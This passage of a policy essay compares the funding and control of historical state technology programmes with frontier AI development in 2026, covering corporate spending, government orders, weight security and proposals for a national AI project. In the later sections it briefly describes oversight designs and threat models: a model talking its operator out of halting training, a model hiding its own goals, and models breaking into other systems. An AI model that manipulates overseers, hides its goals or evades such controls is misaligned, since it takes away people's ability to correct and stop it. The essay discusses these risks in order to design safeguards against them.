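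Converting old costs into modern money raises a similar problem. Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* puts the programme's cost at $264 billion in 2019 dollars, adjusted for inflation. An Apollo that took the same share of the 2019 economy as the original took of its own would have cost $641 billion. The second figure is higher because the economy grew much faster than prices. A new project could therefore be bigger than Apollo by the first measure but not by the second.

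The result also depends on what is counted as part of a programme. Scott Pace, who led the RAND study of GPS, says in Marketplace's *Is NASA's plan to send people back to the moon too costly?* (2025) that the United States spent 1.1 per cent of GDP on space in fiscal year 1964. That is nearly three times Apollo's peak share. CORONA looks cheap partly because its rocket had been developed as a missile, which the Air Force had already paid for.

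Even allowing for that, CORONA's average yearly cost as a share of GDP was about one-fortieth of the Manhattan Project's, and GPS's was about one-sixtieth. Two of the four precedents therefore do not support the idea that a strategic technology needs wartime levels of spending.

The Manhattan Project and Apollo were also exceptional among large scientific projects. Levin and Maas calculate that 0.4 per cent of GDP would have been about $80 billion a year in 2020. The Human Genome Project cost about $400 million a year in modern money, and the multinational ITER fusion reactor was expected to cost an average of just under $2 billion a year during construction.

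### The programmes that nobody cites

People choose precedents because they are famous, and state programmes usually become famous by succeeding. Samos, the film-transmitting satellite programme that ran alongside CORONA, had the same kind of customer and was built to spy on the same rival, but it failed, and hardly anyone cites it as a model.

Energy research is a more expensive example. According to Stine, the federal government spent $118 billion (in 2008 dollars) on energy technology between 1974 and 2008, almost as much as on the Manhattan Project and Apollo together. From 1975 to 1980 the spending averaged $7 billion a year, the same as Apollo's average. President Jimmy Carter called the effort "the moral equivalent of war". Yet most observers consider it less successful than the bomb or the moon landing.

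The Synthetic Fuels Corporation was part of this effort. Congress created it in 1980 to support large projects that industry considered too risky, and it closed within about six years. Oil prices had fallen, the projects raised environmental objections, the Reagan administration did not support the corporation, and it had management problems.

The older precedent kept its appeal after this experience. In 2009 members of the House of Representatives proposed a "New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence". The bill listed seven goals, including cheaper alternative-fuel cars, more efficient buildings, safer nuclear waste and fusion power. The House rejected the proposal, offered as an amendment, by 256 votes to 172.

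Stine emphasises that energy research had conflicting goals and commercial customers. This is a plausible explanation for its disappointing results, but many other explanations would also fit two successes and one disappointment. For instance, energy research never took more than 0.1 per cent of GDP in a year, and the fall in oil prices removed much of the reason for it.

### Soviet and Chinese programmes

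The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and China in 1964. Neither had private contractors, so private firms were not essential for building a bomb. Both had a state customer with a single goal and close attention from the country's leaders. But the two cases are not independent evidence, because the Soviet programme used stolen American designs and China received Soviet technical help until about 1960.

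American officials watched China's nuclear weapons programme through CORONA satellites. McDonald dates the first satellite picture of the Lop Nor test site to December 1961. In August 1964 the pictures indicated that the site could be ready in about two months, and China exploded its first device there that October.

The Soviet programme to land people on the moon also had a state customer and a clear goal, yet it failed. Design bureaus competed for money and authority. All four launches of the N1 rocket failed between 1969 and 1972, and the government later abandoned it. A single directing office might have helped, although CORONA kept working through years of disputes between the CIA and the Air Force.

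Russia's satellite navigation system, GLONASS, is better evidence for the value of steady funding. It reached full strength, with 24 satellites, in the mid-1990s, just as the Russian state was running out of money. By 2001 only about half a dozen were working.

### How often the government was in control

The four programmes also share state control, because people selected them for it. Finding out how unusual such control is requires starting from a list of important technologies that includes ones governments did not run.

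Bill Anderson-Samways compiled an unpublished list of this kind for 1880 to 2023, and another researcher used it to help forecast whether the US government will control the first artificial general intelligence (AGI). The researcher counts the government as in control if it could make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment just before the technology first succeeded. A joint project with companies or other countries can count, even if the government does not own the patents, but regulation alone does not.

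| Technologies | Under US government control | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.7 of 27.5 | 28% |
| From the world wars and the Cold War | 5.4 of 15.5 | 35% |
| From peacetime | 2.3 of 12 | 19% |
| High cost | 3 of 8 | 38% |
| Low or medium cost | 4.7 of 19.5 | 24% |

The fractions arise because some technologies had several developers. The electronic computer, for example, counts as one-third government-controlled, while the car and the laser count as zero. "High cost" means the final developer spent the equivalent of more than a billion dollars today, after adjusting for the size of the economy.

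By this count, between two and three important technologies were outside government control for each one inside it. The list is not a random sample, and even if it were, 27.5 cases would be compatible with an overall rate of government control anywhere from about 15 to 47 per cent. The differences between the groups are much less certain than the overall rate. If one of the eight costly technologies changed category, the rate for that group would become 25 or 50 per cent. The gap between the wartime and peacetime rates could easily be due to chance, and it may reflect other unusual features of the years from 1914 to 1991.

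The list also oddly omits the gene-editing method CRISPR and the F-35 fighter, and it mixes broad fields such as nanotechnology with specific laboratory results. One reader objected that it includes the standard model of particle physics but not quantum mechanics or relativity. The researcher accepted that the selection can look arbitrary but thought it still gave a reasonable approximation.

The figure for contractors depends on such judgements. The researcher finds that contractors completed only 22 per cent of the government-controlled technologies, but gets this result partly by classing the people on the Manhattan Project as government employees. DuPont ran Hanford and Union Carbide ran K-25, so classing people by employer would give a higher figure.

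The researcher found no obvious decline since 1945 in the share of technologies under government control, though with so few cases a real decline could be hard to detect. A steady decline in the government's role would make the old cases a poor guide. America's share of research spending among seven large economies did fall, from an estimated 52 per cent in 1961 to 39 per cent in 2020.

For AGI, the researcher gives illustrative rates of government control of about 20 per cent if the next decade is peaceful and 30 per cent if it brings a cold war with China. Counting each costly technology three times, because frontier AI is expensive, gives 31 per cent. These rates are starting points for a forecast, since they ignore everything specific to AI, including who is building it now. But five of the eight costly cases did not have government control, which is evidence against treating it as the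 normal outcome for a powerful and expensive technology.

A list of inventions also leaves out programmes that produced none, including one in AI. DARPA (formerly ARPA) spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative from 1983 to 1993. Levin and Maas describe its aim as something like what people now call AGI, and conclude that DARPA started before researchers understood the problem well enough to solve it with more money. They don't take this as proof that a later attempt would fail, and argue that even if nine out of ten such efforts came too early, governments would still have to take the possibility of the tenth seriously.

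## Who owns, pays for and guards frontier AI in 2026

DARPA's $100 million a year made the government an important sponsor of AI research in the 1980s. In December 2026, private companies own the leading American models, pay for nearly all the work and guard the results themselves. The government buys some of their services and can restrict what they supply to foreigners, but it has mostly asked for their cooperation.

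### Private money

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending (on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment) for 2026, 77 per cent more than they spent in 2025. The Financial Times compiled the figure, which Tom's Hardware (2026) reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans.

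The American economy produces roughly $32 trillion a year, so $725 billion is about 2.3 per cent of GDP, compared with 0.4 per cent for the Manhattan Project in its most expensive year. The 2.3 per cent figure overstates American spending on AI, because Amazon also builds warehouses, all four companies put data centres in other countries, and many of the new machines will run ordinary business software. But if only half of the money went to AI inside the United States, the share would still be more than twice the Manhattan Project's peak.

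Federal spending on AI is tiny beside the $725 billion that the four companies plan to spend. *The rise of the military-technology complex*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, examined nine AI firms and found that the Defense Department had earmarked more than $5.8 billion for their work in the last fiscal year. That equals 0.8 per cent of the four companies' planned spending and about 0.6 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. The figure leaves out civilian agencies and most of the department's technology suppliers, but even a federal total ten times as large would equal only 8 per cent of the companies' planned spending.

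Outsiders would struggle to work out the true total. The Pentagon now prefers to buy software through "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from the standard contracting rules and leave almost everything open to negotiation, including who owns the intellectual property. It made about 1,700 such awards in 2019 and 7,400 in 2024, when they were worth $18 billion across all kinds of technology. Congress receives an annual list, but the public does not. The department's inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the Pentagon did not know how many agreements it had or what they were worth. CORONA's managers avoided open bidding to protect a secret, while today's officials mainly want to buy faster. In both cases, the public cannot see much of what the government bought.

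### Anthropic's shareholders and suppliers

Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. Investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each, for $81.3 billion. Anthropic expected to receive about $79.4 billion of this, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, with the rest going to existing shareholders. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports a further $26 billion in planned private share sales to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which would bring the total to more than $107 billion.

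Anthropic's proceeds from the public sale alone were more than twice the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project. The sale covered only about 5.8 per cent of the company's equity, which was worth about $1.4 trillion in total at the sale price, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026).

Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, roughly thirteen times as much as a year earlier, and about $17 billion of it came in the third quarter. The company reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, but $94.3 billion of that reflected changes in the value of financing agreements, mainly notes convertible into shares, which became more valuable as the company did. Excluding those changes, the loss was about $10 billion.

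No single customer accounted for more than 10 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, so a government agency could have paid it at most about $3.3 billion over those nine months. Anthropic could have survived losing that business. The satellite company GeoEye was much more vulnerable in 2012, when threatened cuts to one government contract led it to merge with its main competitor.

Anthropic's heaviest obligations are to its suppliers. It has committed to about $895 billion of computing capacity and infrastructure, with about $70 billion of it due within twelve months. That $70 billion is slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate, before paying salaries, so it has to keep growing quickly or keep raising money. DuPont could build Hanford for its costs plus a dollar because the Treasury carried the risk, whereas Anthropic's risk falls on its shareholders, lenders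 and suppliers. Two of its investors, Google and Microsoft, are also competitors.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, promised on the day of the listing to take as long as necessary to make the models safe and not to "bend to either business or political pressure". This gave investors notice of possible delays. But the company itself judges what is necessary, and the promise will be hardest to keep if a delay makes it difficult to pay the company's computing bills.

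### What Washington has directed

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump compared to the Manhattan Project, is the US government's most ambitious AI programme. His order of November 2025 directed the energy secretary to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, train scientific models on it, and apply them to at least twenty problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. Companies and universities run most of these laboratories for the government, an arrangement that dates from the wartime project. The mission does not have a wartime budget, because an executive order can't appropriate money and the work depends on what Congress provides. The mission aims to use AI in science, and leaves AI companies in charge of building general-purpose frontier models.

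In 2026 Trump signed another order, asking companies to give the government thirty days to review new models before releasing them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes it as a softened version of an earlier White House proposal. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's AI adviser, made changes before approving it. Thirty days may be enough for officials to learn what a model can do, but the review is voluntary, so the order gives them no way to block a model's release.

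The government has been able to do more with export controls, the kind of law that once restricted strong encryption. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's frontier models, went offline because the government applied these controls. The government did not need a stake in the company or a contract with it. Export controls work much better on such a model than they did on Phil Zimmermann's encryption program, because customers use Claude over the internet while Anthropic keeps the weights and can switch off access.

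On 5 June Trump also said the government might take direct stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the remark to a proposal by the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. At the price of the November share sale, a tenth of Anthropic would cost about $140 billion, roughly 24 times the defence awards to all nine firms in the Bulletin's count. The companies could give the government shares, but they would presumably want something in return. Either way, a minority shareholder does not normally choose a company's goals or halt its projects.

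On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers of control:

- Each company monitors what its models can do during training and use, and tries to ensure that they do not break into other computer systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
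- An outside auditor or evaluator tests the same controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The layers resemble a bank's financial controls, and they could catch many problems if the people in them are competent and free to speak. But Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord also names no common auditor or standard testing method, so two companies could both pass while meeting very different standards.

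Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer among its members. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff, so it has the high-level access that Vannevar Bush had in 1941. Its stated job is to coordinate federal work on AI and to consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. The agencies it coordinates pay for very little of frontier AI, whereas Bissell's small office could tell Lockheed what to build because it was paying for the satellite.

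### The Pentagon as one customer among many

The Defense Department is the only buyer of aircraft carriers and is used to setting the terms. It has no such position in Silicon Valley, where one of its former procurement specialists said in 2021 that it was "not even an important minority buyer".

Early in 2026 this led to an open quarrel with Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that kill without human oversight. Officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, the Cold War law behind the DX priority rating, which lets the president require companies to accept government orders. They instead labelled Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, and Anthropic challenged them in court. Nearly 1,000 Google employees and about a hundred from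 OpenAI signed an open letter urging their companies to refuse the same demands.

That spring, Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, SpaceX and others agreed to provide AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. The public knows little about the terms, though OpenAI has said its technology will not be used for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Unlike the contractors at Oak Ridge, Anthropic could refuse the government and keep selling to everyone else, and its revenue grew enormously in the months that followed. The Pentagon could turn to several other companies that offered comparable models, so competition between suppliers protected both sides. If one company drew far ahead, competition would protect the Pentagon much less, and officials would have a stronger reason to use the Act. Whether the Act can force a company to retrain a model or remove its safeguards, rather than deliver an existing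 product sooner, is a harder legal question than any raised by priority ratings for copper.

### Who guards the weights

The state protected the secrets of the nuclear programme, but AI companies guard their own weights with their own staff and money.

Anthropic described some of this work on 30 November, when Amodei published an essay on regulation. The company had postponed pre-training, the long first stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. It planned to use the time to protect its weights better and to improve alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic now requires staff to train and run its most sensitive models only on computing clusters with tightly restricted access. It has also moved dozens of technical employees to safety, security and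 related work, with more than a hundred others to follow, and is replacing outside software with its own wherever it can. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell the day the essay appeared, after investors noticed how quickly Claude was helping Anthropic replace such products.

La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious they were or how many remain, but it shows both a large effort and how much needed fixing at a company that already marketed itself as cautious. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay. Still, Anthropic evidently did not think its defences in November were good enough for the model it was about to train.

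The restricted clusters are a form of compartmentation, which could not stop a spy like Klaus Fuchs because his job required access. A thief could also use stolen weights much sooner than the Soviet Union could use Fuchs's information, because the Soviets first had to build factories.

Security also puts a private company at a disadvantage that Groves never faced, because he had no domestic competitor. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that pauses development to improve its security gives its rivals time to catch up, even though the whole country would suffer if a foreign government stole the model.

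The state contributes to security most visibly by limiting what reaches China. Export controls on advanced chips make stolen weights less useful, because a thief needs chips to run them. Lawmakers are negotiating over three bills that would tighten these controls, including one that would track Nvidia's chips more closely after they are sold abroad. They may add the bills to defence legislation that has to pass before the end of the year. Amodei supports all three. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) says he also wants to cut off remote access from China to data centres, protect companies' weights and algorithmic secrets, and act against distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of a better one. An ordinary customer account can supply those answers, so even perfect protection of the weights would not prevent distillation.

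### The companies ask for binding rules

By July the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that they agreed on independent testing and an American-led body but differed over how large a part Washington should play. In September Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that the companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up.

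In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still rejects a halt to AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes a law requiring companies at or near the frontier to assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or selling it. Government agencies or approved outsiders would test the model, and independent evaluators inside each company would have nearly the same access as employees. The authorities could block training or use if a model's safeguards were inadequate for its abilities.

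Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. The wait would slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human involvement, and give researchers time to study each model first. Anthropic is trying a voluntary wait of 14 days. The difference gives some indication of how much longer the company thinks it could wait if its rivals had to do the same.

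Hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They wrote that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding". VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Altman and Brockman's memo proposed requiring companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, saw "no path forward without regulation".

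These proposals would leave ownership and funding unchanged. Their closest precedent is the reactor licences of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let power companies into an industry the state had closed to them. The AI companies, by contrast, are already in business and are asking for a regulator that could shut them down, at least temporarily. Amodei's stated reason is that even one company that abandons its voluntary commitments can put the public at risk.

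Eleven weeks after his first essay, VandeHei and Allen reported no new laws and no real enforcement. Democratic victories in the midterm elections have improved the chances of a safety law, but Trump argues that strict rules would help China catch up.

Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would suit the industry's dominant firms and shut out competitors. He argued that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. People who fear AI more than Amodei does suspect instead that the rules would be too weak. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate", and a company that helps to write the law may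 well get its own standards written into it.

Sacks's objection is weak for the companies Amodei says he wants to regulate. A newcomer that can spend on computing at the scale of Anthropic's $70 billion a year can also afford auditors, and a waiting period would first affect whichever company has the most capable model. The objection is much stronger if the law also covers smaller models, as some safety advocates want because people can download them and remove their safeguards. The businesses that customise those models could not easily afford what Amodei proposes for Anthropic.

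## What a state AI programme could take from the precedents

Amodei's proposed regulator would leave companies in charge of building frontier AI. A government that wanted more control, or to build more itself, could choose among four kinds of programme with precedents in the earlier cases.

| Form | Precedent | Who would set the goal | Who would own the data centres | Who would own the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
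| Single state project | Manhattan Project | Government | Government, or companies working only for it | Government |
| State sites, private operators | Oak Ridge, Los Alamos | Government, with the operator's advice | Government | Whoever the contract names |
| Small buying office | CORONA, commercial imagery | Government, for what it buys | Companies | Usually companies |
| Open infrastructure | GPS | Government | Government | Government, perhaps publishing them |

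The forms overlap, since the Manhattan Project was a single state project that relied on private operators.

### A single project under state direction

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects a national project and considers it the least bad option. He argues that start-ups cannot keep out a determined foreign intelligence service, and that no chief executive should have sole command of what might become the most powerful weapon in the world. He adds that competing companies might rush past safety problems, whereas a merged project could use part of its lead to solve them.

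Aschenbrenner doesn't think researchers would have to become government employees. The Pentagon might deal with the project much as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or the government might form a joint venture with the AI laboratories and cloud companies. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars. He wants the Senate to confirm the key officials, so that Congress would know more about the project than it did about the atomic bomb. Companies could sell civilian products once the most dangerous period had passed.

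Sam Altman of OpenAI has said it might be better if the government built AGI, though he thought this unlikely on the current path, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

Aschenbrenner's argument about command is more persuasive against chief executives than in favour of presidents. He trusts the state because laws, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained it for centuries. But he also warns that a chief executive with superintelligence could stage a coup without the staff's cooperation, because AI would be doing most of their work. The same systems would also make a president less dependent on generals who might refuse illegal orders.

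Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the government should run such a project, but proposes seven features to make one safer:

- Technical staff report to the leadership at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability. Urgent warnings could follow the model of CRITIC, an intelligence alert system that cut the time for critical reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one.
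- Any technical worker can have a training run stopped, as Toyota's assembly workers can stop a production line. A designated colleague carries out the order and stays away from the model while on duty, so that it can't talk that person out of it. Longer pauses need more senior approval.
- A civilian board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, decides whether to train a larger model or use it internally. The four physicists who advised on the bomb in 1945 had no such power.
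- One team audits the safety work and another estimates the risk, so that the people deciding whether to proceed do not also supply the estimate.
- A separate office tracks rival countries and plans for crises. The builders should not do this themselves, because they could justify haste by exaggerating a rival's progress.
- A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with a future treaty. American and Soviet scientists worked together on checking nuclear tests in 1988, while their governments were still rivals.
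- The board limits how much AI research the project hands over to AI. If automation made development thirty times faster, people might need thirty times as many hours to review it.

Before each major stage, Hastings-Woodhouse would require the staff to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. She thinks nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so her rules would delay AGI. She accepts that delay, but a government that had started the project to win a race might not, and would then be under pressure to waive the rules.

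Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, object to the project itself. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours building the means for an international halt to frontier AI. They expect other governments to see an American project as a bid for a decisive military advantage. China might speed up its own work or threaten sabotage, and Russia might threaten nuclear war. Haste would also leave the Americans less time to notice that a model had goals of its own and was hiding them.

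Barnett and Scher rate both a national project and continued private development as high-risk for loss of control. On their ratings, a national project lowers the risk of misuse by terrorists and other malicious users from high to low, but raises the risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule from medium to high. These ratings are two researchers' judgements, not measurements, but they identify a real trade-off. Barnett and Scher also concede that a government wanting to stop AI development would find it easier with fewer developers.

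### State sites with private operators

The government's wartime arrangement with the University of California at Los Alamos spread widely. *Historical perspective*, an archived page about Sandia National Laboratories, counted 19 laboratories and nearly a dozen plants that the government owned but outside organisations managed.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a related institution for the Commerce Department, an independently run centre with federal funding. The case for such centres is that they have some of a private organisation's flexibility but work for one agency over many years. This one would supply scientific advice on matters such as export controls rather than compete with Anthropic or OpenAI.

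The existing laboratories can also produce training data that companies want. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* points out that the laboratories' supercomputers can generate new data by simulating nuclear reactions, weapons effects and the decay of materials in unmatched detail.

The government's current plan is closer to renting out land. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that the Trump administration wanted private data centres at 16 national laboratories. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the companies had the capital and might pay with rent and a share of their computing. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2025), a national security think tank, supported the idea as a way to build data centres faster. But unlike at Oak Ridge, where the state owned the factory and the uranium, it would own only the land, so a departing company could take the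 chips and the model weights.

To copy Oak Ridge properly, the government would have to buy the chips, replace them every few years and secure ownership of the weights by contract. Even then, if the operator left, the government would keep less than it did at Hanford, where another company ran the same reactors after DuPont gave up the site following the war. An AI company could leave behind a working data centre and a model that rivals would overtake within months, while its researchers took their knowledge elsewhere.

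### A small office that buys

Bissell's office ran CORONA by setting a goal and paying companies to meet it, and the NRO now buys pictures from satellites it doesn't own. The economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye wants something similar for AI in *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025). His model is the federal partnership with drug companies that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. The government ordered doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work, so companies could prepare to make them during the trials.

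Laye's goal is an AI system that can do machine-learning research well enough to make ten years of progress in one. Officials would define this goal precisely, set the tests, fund a few ambitious projects in public laboratories and start-ups, coordinate computing power and protect the work from spies.

Laye draws on a workshop of six professional forecasters and five policy experts. They doubted that the government could manage frontier AI directly, because the talent and leadership were already in private companies, but they saw a clear need for government help with security. Laye concludes that a new Manhattan Project is not feasible, but a forecasting exercise cannot establish that. He is also "certain" that his own plan would succeed within a year, and gives little reason for it.

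Doctors could measure the vaccine programme's result, because fewer vaccinated than unvaccinated people fell ill. Nobody has an equally clear test of whether an AI programme has done ten years of research in one year. AI companies also need guaranteed orders much less than vaccine makers did, because they have many other customers.

A buying office would have more influence if it ordered things that ordinary customers don't want. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a defence contract with Nvidia to design chips that could help verify an international agreement. Such a chip might block prohibited calculations, or work only with a valid licence. She cites an estimate that convincing prototypes of one design would take about 18 months. Few businesses would pay extra for a chip that restricts them, so the government would have to be the anchor customer, as it was for commercial satellite imagery.

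### Open infrastructure

GPS gave everyone a signal and let companies compete to build products that used it. Matt Chessen, a former diplomat at RAND, and Craig Martell, who was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, want AI to have similarly wide benefits, but they take Apollo as their model in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025).

They argue that a secret military project would make the public distrust AI, provoke China and concentrate power. It would also come too late, because knowledge of the underlying methods has spread around the world. They think AGI would be useful in so many fields that the greatest gains would go to the country that applied it most widely.

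Their programme has seven objectives. It would spread AI through schools and through local advice offices for small businesses, like those that help farmers. It would develop civilian uses of AI in education, health care, government and cyber defence, and pay for research into AI designs that companies neglect. It would fund safety and security research, build a national collection of data, including records of how experts solve problems, and expand electricity production, especially nuclear power. Finally, diplomats would try to prevent a dangerous escalation with China.

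Chessen and Martell blame the unpopularity of nuclear power on its association with weapons and on fear of radiation. The association with weapons can't be decisive everywhere, because France has nuclear weapons and gets most of its electricity from reactors. Apollo is also an odd model for their plan, because it had one goal and one customer, while the plan has seven objectives and most of the country as customers. Federal energy research, which in Stine's account had conflicting goals and commercial users, is a closer and less encouraging comparison.

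A public AI model would be closer to GPS. The security specialist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, both affiliates of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, propose an "AI Public Option". They define it as "publicly developed and operated AI models run by public institutions under democratic control", as quoted in the center's *Bernie Sanders' AI sovereign wealth fund plan is good* (2026). They say Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories.

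Unlike GPS, such a service would cost more to run as more people used it. Aschenbrenner calls proposals for a public cloud, with a few hundred million dollars of computing for academics, "a category error" because he expects AI to decide wars. His objection depends on that forecast, but the sum is also too small to support a frontier developer. It is less than a tenth of 1 per cent of what the four largest technology companies planned to invest in 2026, though it could support useful research and modest public models.

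### Priority for power, land and chips

Any of these programmes could borrow single features from the precedents, such as the Manhattan Project's first claim on scarce materials. Berg and Ho (2025) estimated what that could achieve in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, written for the research group Epoch AI. By the end of 2027, they estimated, a national project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ floating-point operations (FLOP), the single steps of arithmetic a computer performs. That was about 10,000 times the computing used for GPT-4 and 500 times that used for xAI's Grok 3, the largest run when they wrote.

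They started with money. Spending at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would have come to about $122 billion a year. NASA's peak share during Apollo, which was twice as large because it covered the whole agency, would have come to $244 billion. They then supposed that the project spent the larger sum in each of three years and ran all its chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

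The 0.8 is the share of the money spent on hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, with each dollar buying 30 per cent more computing every year. A dollar's worth of Nvidia's H100 chip performs 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second. The 0.4 is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that training uses, about 40 per cent. A less precise number format doubles that theoretical speed.

As a check, they projected Nvidia's sales and the American share of the world's AI chips. This gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s in the United States and a run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. At the first calculation's 40 per cent utilisation and doubled speed, that many chips would give closer to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the headline figure.

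The two-year gain is measured against the existing trend. The computing used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 500-fold increase takes about four and a half years, so a run of this size would have arrived around the second half of 2029. Berg and Ho thought that combining the country's chips in one organisation would by itself multiply the largest project's computing by four or five, which equals about a year of growth at that rate.

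They estimate that the site would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City's average use. New gas plants due in 2027 would supply 8.8 gigawatts, and the government could give equipment orders priority under the Defense Production Act. The estimate may be too low, because it assumes 40 per cent utilisation, and a chip working at 40 per cent of its theoretical speed can draw far more than 40 per cent of its rated power. If they scaled the estimate down in that proportion, the site could need as much as 18.5 gigawatts, over twice the new gas capacity.

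Private spending has since overtaken the financial part of the estimate, which was $244 billion a year for three years, or $732 billion in total. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026 alone. Even if only a third of that went to AI in the United States, it would roughly match the imagined project's annual budget.

A state project today would therefore gain mainly by combining companies' chips. Companies use many of these chips to serve customers, and the revenue helps to pay for the next ones, so taking them all for 100 days would interrupt those services. Berg and Ho also warn that large runs need smaller trial runs first, which money can't speed up much, and that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips. With about a year left until the end of 2027, the full two-year gain is probably no longer available.

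The government could help with land and power without centralising AI development in one project. OpenAI (2025) asked the Energy Department for faster, standardised permits and for public capital and credit support. The Institute for Progress proposed "special compute zones", partly because Middle Eastern countries were attracting AI companies with cheap power. Faster permits, unlike priority ratings, can increase the supply of power.

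Harsher measures are legally doubtful. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that, read literally, the Defense Production Act might let a president direct so much computing to one project that nobody else could train a frontier model. She adds that others dispute whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts.

### Protecting the weights

Companies probably can't protect their model weights from the best foreign spies without the state's help. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (Tschirhart and Stockton, 2025) describes RAND's five security levels. The lowest stops amateur hackers, and the highest should stop the world's leading espionage organisations, which can have more than 1,000 staff and spend years on one operation. These organisations might recruit an employee, tamper with hardware before delivery, or learn about a model from a building's power use and electromagnetic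 emissions.

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's report, says a national AI project would need the highest level of security. The weights would sit in a guarded building with no connection to outside networks, and investigators would check the origin of every important component. American intelligence agencies have long done this sort of work.

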